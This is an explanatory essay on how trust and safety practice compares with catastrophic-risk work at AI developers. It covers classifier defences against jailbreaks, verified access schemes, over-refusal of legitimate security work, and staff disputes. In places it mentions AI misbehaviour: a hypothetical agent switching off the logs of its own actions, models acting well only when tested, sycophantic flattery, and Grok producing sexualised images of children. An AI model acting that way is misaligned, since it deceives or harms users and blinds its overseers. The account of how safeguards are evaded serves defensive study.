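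Like AI developers, online platforms can contribute to harm through their own products. *Scaling Trust on the Web* (Atlantic Council, 2023) defines trust and safety broadly enough to include harm that a product's features encourage. A social network that recommends posts about extreme diets to a teenager contributes to the harm, but people wrote those posts, and the company can remove them. A chatbot may write a new diet for each person who asks, so there is no single post to take down.

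Sometimes the user and the product are both at fault. In December 2025 a user asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for a sexualised image of two young girls, which it generated and shared. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*, another user then prompted Grok to post an apology, which blamed "a failure in safeguards". The apology is poor evidence of what went wrong, since Grok wrote it in response to a request. A trust and safety team could ban the user who asked for the image, but other users could get similar images until engineers changed the model.

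Companies may also have less legal protection for what their models write. Section 230's protection for platforms covers only information from "another information content provider", which normally means a user. When a chatbot composes the answer, the company that built it is arguably the provider. If courts accept that argument, an AI developer could be liable for an answer where a social network would not be liable for a user's identical post.

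## How does trust and safety help against catastrophic misuse?

Anthropic and OpenAI rely on familiar trust and safety tools, including classifiers, bans, identity checks and investigations, to prevent biological, chemical and large-scale cyber attacks. A trust and safety team can miss some scams every month and still do its job well, but a company can't accept similar misses when someone wants help making a biological weapon, because a single success could kill thousands of people.

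### Checking before the answer

Banning a spammer after a thousand messages still prevents many more, but a ban doesn't take working weapon instructions away from someone who already has them. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run their main checks before or during the model's answer, and accept more false positives when checking for catastrophic misuse than they would for spam.

Bans still have some use, because both companies expect that a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Suppose someone needs 30 answers, and the safeguards block nine in ten of their requests however they word them. They would have to make about 300 requests, and the 270 or so blocks would give investigators plenty of chances to notice the account. The greater danger is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. Someone who had one might get all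 30 answers without triggering a block.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy requires them for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not established that it did. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) divides the protections into safeguards against misuse and security measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

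Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers that scan requests and Claude's answers as it writes them. Staff first drew up a "constitution", a list of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses that is separate from the model specification of the same name. Language models then wrote examples of each kind, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic didn't design them to block every isolated fact, since a single chemical formula is easy to find elsewhere and of little use on its own.

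Slower, more accurate classifiers check conversations afterwards for anything the first classifiers missed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also describes contractors who watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. A bug bounty program pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 to report a universal jailbreak.

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations of it, then train a new classifier on them. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from red-teamers, split by date. Training on variations of the earlier prompts cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying one could take days. The new training also raised false positives on a test of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

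Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which could still mean six to twelve days over a two-month project. Anthropic thinks an attacker would need more continuous help than this, but a patient attacker could save up questions and ask them on a day when a jailbreak worked. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against people who need only a little guidance.

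### Testing the classifiers

In Anthropic's first large test of this approach, 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None found a universal jailbreak that produced answers nearly as detailed as an unprotected model's. Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average.

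In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a language model grades each answer by comparing it with a list of topics that a full answer would cover. By this kind of measure, the successful answers in the public challenge usually contained less detail than an unprotected model's. The comparison may understate what the jailbreaks could do, because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

The original system added 23% to the computing power needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary requests. It also judged requests and answers separately, so attackers could disguise them so that neither looked dangerous on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic addressed these problems.

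The new system reads each answer together with the request. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of dangerous content in the numbers the model computes as it writes. The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, built from a small Claude model, and the system combines their scores:

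final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system blocks the answer if the final score is too high. The probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between the probe's judgements and a separate classifier's than between those of two separate classifiers.

| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
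|---|---|---|---|
| Old design: request and answer judged separately | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as "serious" if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. If the old design still added 23% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add less than 1%.

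Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%. But the version of the old design they built for this study had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new design. They measured the 0.05% rate by running the system in the background on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025.

Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the new system over about 1,700 hours and found one serious jailbreak and no universal one. At the old design's rate, they would have found about four serious jailbreaks. The lower count is encouraging, but a difference of three could be luck. Experts working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the version in the table's third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A determined group might do the same to the newest version.

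A refusal rate of 0.05% means one request in 2,000, which most users would never notice. The refusals fall mainly on the few people who ask about dangerous pathogens. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A virologist could therefore be refused much more often than the average user.

### OpenAI's biological safeguards

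OpenAI introduced a similar system in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites and carry out tasks. It was the first product OpenAI treated as having "High" biological capability under its safety framework. OpenAI's paper *ChatGPT agent* sorts biological help into three categories. Help with weapons has hardly any legitimate use. High-risk "dual-use" help, such as detailed advice on modifying a virus, could serve a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Low-risk help includes general scientific explanations.

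OpenAI trained the model to refuse the first kind and never to give detailed, practical help with the second. A fast classifier also picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a reasoning model, which decides which category an answer belongs to and whether the user may see it. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous answers, but only 65% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI chose to catch as many dangerous answers as possible, knowing that this would sometimes block safe uses.

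*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls these defences moderately robust but warns that sophisticated users might do better than the tests suggest. It points to the model's training, which produced safe responses to 88% of one set of prompts from expert red-teamers. If the training failed on 12% of dangerous requests and the reasoning model missed 16% of the resulting answers, about 2% would get past both. But that assumes the two fail independently, and someone designing a jailbreak would try to defeat both at once. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had the advantage of seeing the monitor's reasoning and rules, found seven universal attacks on early versions. OpenAI says it fixed all seven.

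An ordinary enforcement process backs up these checks. OpenAI's reviewers, who include experts on biological threats, can ban users, and the company may report extreme cases to the police. OpenAI tested this process by putting two days of red-teamers' conversations through it, and staff reviewed and banned all the accounts involved. The test is good evidence that the process works once cases reach it, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would find one careful attacker among millions of users, because the company chose which conversations to send.

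OpenAI also considered whether people could assemble a dangerous plan from individually harmless answers. It gave people without a biology background hour-long quizzes about two biological agents, with and without the product. For one agent, the average score was 50.5% with the product and 44.7% without it. For the other, it was 36.9% with the product and 37.8% without it. OpenAI concluded that the risk was low. But the study could reliably detect only a large effect, and an hour-long quiz is a poor test of what someone could piece together over several months.

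OpenAI has since extended this approach with classifiers that can pause an answer while another model checks it, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI can also make the model refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts whose users seem especially risky. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested the safeguards independently. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused or failed to answer 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

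Astra is also the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI warns that attackers could split an operation into requests that each look acceptable and spread them across several accounts, as people already do with spam and propaganda. OpenAI therefore uses more of the surrounding activity when it monitors high-risk users.

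### What each profession contributed

Neither company organises its safeguards by profession, but the origins of most of them are easy to recognise.

| Measure | Main origin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of permitted and forbidden help | Content moderation | OpenAI's three kinds of biological help |
| Checks on requests and answers | Content moderation and machine-learning research | Anthropic's probe and classifier |
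| Training a model to refuse | Machine-learning research | ChatGPT agent's refusal to help with weapons |
| Reviewing and banning accounts | Trust and safety | OpenAI's two-day test |
| Watching forums and black markets | Threat intelligence, in both trust and safety and security | Anthropic's search for leaked keys |
| Bug bounties and rapid repairs | Information security | Anthropic's payments for universal jailbreaks |
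| Protecting the model's weights | Information security | Anthropic's two-person approval for sensitive actions |

Moderating for catastrophic misuse requires different expertise from moderating a social network. A moderator can learn a rule about nudity fairly quickly, but few moderators could tell whether a laboratory protocol is dangerous. OpenAI had biology experts label every example in its test of the reasoning model.

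### Verified access

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester's requests to a chatbot may look exactly like a criminal's. The tester has the system owner's permission, but a reviewer can't confirm that from the conversation. AI developers therefore offer verified access, which gives approved users help that other people can't get.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers of access since October. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and investigating break-ins, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access also covers authorised penetration testing and developing attack tools, for up to 75 people in an organisation. Specialized Access is for up to 25 people who test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. No tier allows extortion,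 election interference or physical damage.

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details, and applicants for Red Team Access also need evidence of their work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but says Red Team decisions are taking longer because of high demand. It also normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse.

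An organisation that does honest work may still be refused access. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police.

Criminals also have a reason to steal verified accounts. In the ShinyHunters attacks described earlier, they used one stolen Claude key for about three weeks. Anthropic now requires Defense Access members to replace their keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting such keys from them on 15 December. Organisations with higher-tier access must already disable the keys.

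OpenAI started its equivalent scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added higher tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* limits members to systems they own or have permission to test, and forbids them from passing their access to customers. The contract terms let OpenAI suspend a member without a refund. They also make members pay for third-party claims if someone violates the terms using their access.

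The scheme greatly changes what a user can do. Under ordinary access, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a software flaw. With "Daybreak Blue", a level of access for verified defenders, it completed 92%, and its score on authorised attack exercises rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. In a test with a different range of cyber requests, it fully completed only 3.5% even with verified access, so OpenAI still restricts a lot of work for members.

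OpenAI has a similar scheme for biology, open only to organisations. Approved laboratories can get detailed help with some dual-use research, but not with weapons. Anthropic's counterpart is its Life Sciences Verification Program. These checks can establish that a scientist works at a real laboratory, but not that they have good intentions, so both companies still need to monitor use after approval.

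### The cost to legitimate work

In 2026 a developer of security applications complained in *Cyber blocks*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, that Claude Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable in Cursor. The developer wrote that most of their prompts were blocked, with a notice citing restrictions on cyber content. They had tried to apply for verification, but Anthropic referred them to Cursor, where they couldn't find a way to apply. According to a reply, verification would reach enterprise teams first.

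This is one user's account and doesn't include the blocked prompts, so we can't tell how many blocks were mistakes. But Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and attempts to confirm that a flaw is exploitable. It has since opened its program to users of outside platforms that support it. Approved members may still have some permitted work blocked.

OpenAI can act against a flagged account as well as block individual answers. Its terms define "Cyber Abuse" broadly, including malware, password theft and evading detection. They exempt authorised testing and research, but an automated system may fail to recognise an authorised test. For example, repeated attempts to combine several software flaws into one attack can lead to restrictions or a ban. OpenAI admits that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.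 It can invite a flagged user to apply for trusted access instead of banning them, which gives legitimate researchers a way to restore their access. But it withholds details of its safeguards that could help attackers, so researchers may struggle to learn what triggered a flag.

Identity checks affect other users too. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic withdrew both models because it had no immediate way to tell which users were foreign. The article also reports that Anthropic's revised privacy policy allowed it to ask consumers for identification and, depending on the method, to store a scan of their ID, a photo or video, and measurements of their face. Such checks can keep an attacker out, but they also leave Anthropic with sensitive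 data to protect.

### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all these measures require the company to run the model itself. Anthropic's analysis of possible attacks includes someone stealing Claude's weights and either using the model without its classifiers or publishing them. This is why ASL-3 includes security for the weights as well as safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that some later protections, such as preventing misuse by states, would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve alone.

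When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download it, and bans and identity checks no longer help. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo that with further training. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. The licence may prohibit making weapons, but it is unlikely to deter someone willing to attack a city.

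Account controls on Claude and ChatGPT are most valuable while those models can give an attacker significantly more help than any downloadable model. If a company's model becomes able to help a beginner make a weapon nine months before a downloadable model does, the company's controls could deny most attackers that help for those nine months. After that, they would mainly stop people who lacked the skill or patience to run a model themselves. In cybersecurity, verified defenders could use the nine months to find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Biologists would have a harder task, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than repairing software.

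## Where does trust and safety clash with catastrophic-risk teams?

Trust and safety staff and catastrophic-risk teams use many of the same safeguards, but they can disagree about who is dangerous, which harms to prioritize, when to release a model and what to test. These disagreements are easier to find in published arguments than in accounts from inside the companies, where most recorded disputes are between people worried about safety and people in a hurry to launch products.

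### The user or the model

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treats human misuse and misaligned AI as separate kinds of failure. Its examples of misuse, such as phishing and personalised propaganda, would be routine cases for a trust and safety team. Misalignment is a fault in the model's own behaviour, so there may be no abuser for that team to find.

The best reason to concentrate on users is that some of them are already doing harm. The people described in published threat reports have victims, are paid by others, and return with new methods after a ban. A company that moved its investigators from romance scams to studying scheming models would be neglecting known victims to address harm that is still hypothetical.

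Suppose an accountant asks an AI agent to cut her firm's computing costs, and the agent saves money by switching off the logs that record its own actions. An abuse investigator would find that the customer had made an innocent request. Banning her wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would do the same for the next customer. Catastrophic-risk teams worry about a more capable model that does such things on purpose and behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

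The remedies can also conflict. A model that follows every instruction is less likely to act on plans of its own, but it will also follow a fraudster's instructions. Training it to question users' motives protects the fraudster's victims, but gives the model more practice at overruling people. If an agent finds signs of fraud in a customer's accounts, staff have to decide whether it should carry on, stop or tell someone. Someone who mainly fears criminals and someone who mainly fears disobedient models could reasonably disagree about which it should do.

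### A million small harms

Arguments for working on catastrophic risk often rest on expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao links this reasoning to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Many members of what she calls OpenAI's "Safety clan" were early adherents of the movement.

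Suppose people use a model to commit a million small harms a year, such as scams that each cost someone a little money. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster a billion times as bad as one of those scams. If each scam counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm per year is the same:

scams: 1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,000

disaster: 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

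After five years, the trust and safety team would have about five million scams to study. The probability that the catastrophic-risk team would have no disaster to study is:

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

So the two teams could be doing equally important work, yet the catastrophic-risk team would have a 99.5% chance of going five years without an incident to point to. It would also struggle to show progress. The trust and safety team could see within weeks that it had halved the number of scams, but if the catastrophic-risk team halved the chance of disaster, the probability of five years without one would rise from 99.5% to 99.75%, a change nobody would notice.

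Five years without a disaster wouldn't prove that the risk was low, either. A company with a 45% chance of disaster each year would still have a 5% chance of getting through five years without one. To rule out a yearly risk above one in a thousand with 95% confidence, it would need about 3,000 years without a disaster.

A sceptic might put the yearly chance at one in 100,000. The disaster would then account for only 1% as much expected harm as the scams, which would be a good reason to put most of the staff on scams. The company's priorities therefore depend heavily on which estimate it uses, but its own experience can do little to show which is right. Someone who began by giving each estimate a 50% chance of being right would still give the higher one 49.9% after five years without such a disaster.

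A real objection to putting rare disasters first is that if experience can't correct a probability, people can choose one that suits them, and a large enough imagined disaster will outweigh any number of actual victims. Hao criticises the "arbitrary numbers" in another effective altruist calculation, about whether it does more good to get rich and give the money away, and the criticism applies equally here.

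But a company that ignores a possible disaster is in effect estimating its risk at zero. To do better than guess, catastrophic-risk teams look for evidence they can gather before anyone is hurt, such as tests of how much a model helps a beginner plan an attack. Some of these tests are poor, such as the hour-long biology quizzes for ChatGPT agent, but better ones could narrow the range of believable estimates.

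### Counting people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a typical prevalence measure for users in distress. It estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally. The groups overlap. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million, so the percentages correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

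Small errors can distort percentages this low. If a classifier found every user with signs of psychosis but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, its count would be about twice the true number. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

The figures also count signs of distress, which many of these people would have shown without ever using ChatGPT. Steven Adler, who once managed product safety at OpenAI, complained in an essay reprinted by DT Next that the company had left out historical comparisons, so the public couldn't tell whether things had improved. OpenAI reported that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses in these conversations. That is useful evidence about the model's answers, but it doesn't show whether more or fewer users were in distress than a year earlier.

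Still, OpenAI can count again next month and compare. Nobody can do that with a one-in-a-thousand disaster.

Because the conversations are so rare, OpenAI supplemented its counts with tests on difficult examples selected to provoke bad answers. On more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, its automated graders rated 92% of the new model's responses acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. These tests are much like the ones catastrophic-risk teams run when they give a model dangerous tasks before release, and trust and safety teams have to work more like those teams as a harm gets rarer.

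Common harms can also be missing from the statistics if nobody looks for them. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's investigations team had been looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It had built a classifier for text about self-harm years before, but noticing that a person is unwell is a different task from blocking text.

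### Releasing and correcting, or holding back

Platforms usually learned about abuse from products that people were already using. OpenAI had prepared for people to use GPT-3 for propaganda, but it learned after release that users wanted to write medical spam. The case for releasing a model and then correcting its problems is that users will always think of uses that staff didn't, so a company that waits until it has foreseen every abuse will never release anything.

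Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune (2025) that this approach works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them. He added that it might not be practical for OpenAI, because some of its systems could differ significantly from earlier ones.

*What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) makes a fuller case for learning from platforms. Antonina Vykhrest worked on safety at TikTok and the video game company Rockstar Games, and is now a research fellow at the French Center for AI Safety. She argues that AI developers don't have time to repeat platforms' mistakes. Islamic State had been posting material for years before the big platforms formally shared information about it through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Lawmakers reacting to a crisis also produced blunt rules;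 her example is NetzDG, a German law on illegal online speech.

Vykhrest draws five lessons from this history. Companies should put social scientists and other experts on the teams that make decisions, build safety in from the start, and publish their failures. They should also prepare for unintended harms and involve the people a product might hurt in designing it. Companies can do most of this before anyone gets hurt. Her advice to build safety in from the start is an argument for delay, so a platform veteran needn't favor early release. She thinks adding safety after launch costs far more and works less well, but she gives no figures.

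Vykhrest's lesson about unintended harms transfers less well to catastrophic risks, because it depends on detecting harm quickly and learning from it. Suppose a company learns enough from each wave of scams to halve the next one. After ten waves, the problem would be about a thousand times smaller. A company can't rely on the same process for engineered pandemics, because the first might do irreversible damage. She accepts that loss of control and weapons development make the potential harm different in kind from social media's, but she doesn't explain how companies could learn from incidents when even one would be unacceptable.

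Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes the same objection to OpenAI's approach in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argues that if AI is improving exponentially, a company that reacts only to effects it can already observe will react too late. Precautions that worked on one model may also fail on the next.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, sees a tension in OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI thinks AI progress is continuous and sees this as a reason for optimism, yet it also expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and the resulting world to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, MIRI considers this prediction reasonable but thinks it depends on new processes, such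 as AI improving itself, rather than on existing trends continuing.

Trager's point about small changes seems central to the clash. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, misuse of one gives some warning about the next, and a company can release a model and correct problems without taking a large risk. After a big jump in capability, earlier experience may be a poor guide. But if the company holds the model back, staff learn much less about how strangers would use it. Giving verified users access first is a compromise, though those users are the least likely to misuse the model as criminals would.

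### Protecting a product or judging a model

A trust and safety team usually protects a particular product. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* argues that the debate about AI has focused on whether general-purpose models are safe and neglected the products people use. Its examples are chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm and tools that people use to make sexual images of others without consent.

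The same model might run a talking toy and a search tool for lawyers. A frank description of a murder would be fine in the search tool but terrible in the toy, so it is hard to call the model safe or unsafe without knowing which product it is in. The toy's maker can also add protections that model training can't provide, such as a bedtime or a way for parents to read the conversations.

Catastrophic-risk teams have good reasons to test the model itself, often with its safeguards removed. Thieves who copied a model's weights would get none of the protections around it. A customer can put the model into a product that the AI developer never tested. If the model can't help anyone make a weapon, theft and untested products matter much less.

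Whether a model seems safe to release can depend on which level of access is considered. In tests of exploiting software flaws, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% under ordinary access and 92% under verified access. Someone responsible for ordinary users might conclude from the 2.4% that the safeguards work, while someone worried about stolen accounts or stolen weights would pay more attention to the 92%. They could disagree about whether to release the model even if they accepted every measurement.

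### OpenAI after ChatGPT

The most detailed account of how such worries played out inside a company is a November 2023 Atlantic article by Hao and Charlie Warzel, based on interviews with ten current and former OpenAI employees. According to a passage that Willison (2023) quoted, ChatGPT's launch a year earlier was so low-key that many staff who weren't directly involved, including some in safety jobs, did not notice it. Some who did know bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

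Hao and Warzel reported that OpenAI's safety teams wanted to slow down, while the product side wanted to build on ChatGPT's success. The safety teams worked on getting ChatGPT to refuse abusive requests, but struggled to build a function that would automatically ban repeat offenders, a basic tool at any social network. According to passages that sculd reposted in *Safety and Research were Sacrificed for Profit under Altman*, OpenAI moved some of its already small trust and safety staff from other kinds of abuse to a more pressing problem. Some employees had mental health difficulties under the growing strain.

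The release of GPT-4 in 2023 also frustrated OpenAI's alignment team. Many of its members thought the company had launched the model too quickly and that their own safety work on it was insufficient. A growing number feared that more advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. But the team also worked to stop the model from producing toxic speech, which was a concern of trust and safety too, so the two groups' work overlapped.

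In *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023), Hao said in an interview that the main division was between people who wanted to commercialise the technology and people who feared existential risk. When users began to abuse ChatGPT in the ordinary ways that trust and safety teams handle, the second group took this as proof that it had been right to want to slow down. The article is good evidence of a shared complaint about speed, but it doesn't describe a dispute between trust and safety and the alignment team.

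Hao and Warzel's reporting is also weak evidence about why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, nearly every party to the dispute insisted it was not about a particular disagreement over safety or about one side wanting to go faster. Those denials don't contradict what employees told Hao and Warzel about the preceding year, since a company can have a long-running argument about speed and a boardroom crisis with a different cause.

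Later reports describe a similar division. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, according to Fortune (2024). Sun Journal reported that some of the people who tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks felt rushed to meet its launch date. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compares the company's dissenters with the "conscientious objectors" at Meta and Google before them. Trust and safety veterans would recognise the experience, even if they worried about different harms.

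Calvin French-Owen published his recollections of OpenAI in July 2025, after just over a year there, during which the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people (Willison, 2025). He wrote that many people worked on safety, and that he saw more focus on practical risks than on theoretical ones. The practical risks he listed were hate speech, abuse, political manipulation, biological weapons, self-harm and prompt injection. The theoretical ones were an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and AI that seeks power.

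French-Owen grouped biological weapons with hate speech, although one could kill thousands of people and the other is a standard moderation problem. He separates harm that people do with a model from harm that a model does by itself. If he is right about where the effort went, catastrophic misuse was getting attention alongside everyday abuse, while the study of dangerous models had fallen behind. One person's impressions of a company that tripled in size are limited evidence, and he acknowledged that some staff did work on the theoretical risks. But Tech Brew reported that a company representative replied "That's not, like, a thing" when The New Yorker asked in April 2026 to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety.

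### Separate communities

People in trust and safety describe distance between themselves and AI safety teams more often than hostility. A session at the TrustCon conference in San Francisco in July 2024 was called "Trust & Safety x Responsible AI: Bridging the Gap". Agustina Callegari, in *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety*, reports that the trust and safety and AI communities had developed "somewhat independently". Dave Willner told the session that the two communities had become better connected but still had significant gaps in their safety practices. Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, said there was plenty of research on AI safety but still little practical experience of how people might exploit AI products.

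Callegari says, for example, that staff who assemble training data may not know the established procedures for handling illegal material, and that machine learning engineers may never have written a policy or dealt with a regulator. Training or a few well-chosen hires could reduce these gaps in knowledge. However, this complaint comes from the trust and safety side, at its own conference, and "responsible AI" covers much more than catastrophic risk. The World Economic Forum's article also argues that the fields are often isolated, but it describes practitioners at the working level as "deeply engaged with each other".

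Research on academics finds a similar distance between AI safety, which focuses on advanced systems and existential risk, and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as bias. An analysis of 6,442 papers from twelve major machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025 found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the fields, and removing a few of the best-connected people sharply increased the separation.

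The 80% figure does not by itself prove that researchers in the two fields avoid each other. If nine in ten researchers belonged to one field and all chose partners at random, 82% of pairs would still come from the same field. The dependence on a few people who connect the fields is more informative. A company could similarly lose the connection between trust and safety and catastrophic risk if only one or two people have worked in both and they leave.

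In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers, divided almost equally between AI safety and AI ethics. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers more with anticipating risks from AI's growing capabilities. Researchers in both fields were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

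Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of handling the division. In "radical confrontation", each side tries to discredit the other. In "disengagement", the two sides refuse to discuss their differences. In "compartmentalized coexistence", the two sides share conferences or divide up the work without considering how the parts interact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the fourth, "critical bridging", in which the two sides set out their real disagreements and look for problems to work on together.

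This evidence about AI developers is indirect, because AI ethics is an academic field and trust and safety is an operational job. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also chose not to study the communities themselves, which they say would require anthropological or sociological work. Still, their description of coexistence plausibly fits companies that assign fraud to one team and scheming models to another. They warn that both fields can then miss important problems. The distress among OpenAI's users may be an example, since it was a sign of neither criminal use nor a model escaping control.

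### Models with no customers

The division of work would change considerably if companies stopped releasing their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that more than two dozen sources described fears at Anthropic and OpenAI that unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, summarises the sources as saying that the most advanced models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control even during internal testing. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful ones.

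Most trust and safety tools do little when a model is available only inside the company that developed it. There are no public users to ban for spam or to report bad answers, and a count of harmful conversations would cover only the company's staff, who are few and unrepresentative of the public.

Some of the work would remain. An employee could misuse a powerful model to spy on someone or steal from the company, and an investigator could handle that much like a customer case. The profession's methods might also help with models that act on their own. Someone who has connected hundreds of fake accounts to one operator knows how to find a pattern in a long record of individually harmless actions, and OpenAI is already recruiting abuse investigators to look for models that evade restrictions. But investigators could no longer assume that a person was behind the pattern, and a ban would be useless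 against a model that the company was running.

Narrower products with limited access would give trust and safety more to do, because someone would have to vet customers, as OpenAI's first reviewers did with GPT-3. The public would be safer from scams that used the strongest model, but a dangerous model could still cause harm from inside the company. Preventing that would depend mainly on information security and on the people who study the model's behaviour.

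## How much authority do trust and safety staff have?

Trust and safety staff ban users every day without asking the chief executive, but they have much less power over products. In the disputes that have become public, they could advise against a launch or a rule, but senior managers made the decision. Managers can also overrule staff on individual cases, as OpenAI's managers reportedly did when some employees wanted to tell the police about the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack.

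### A launch despite testers' doubts

Companies rarely describe the objections they overrode, but OpenAI does so in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The post concerns an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

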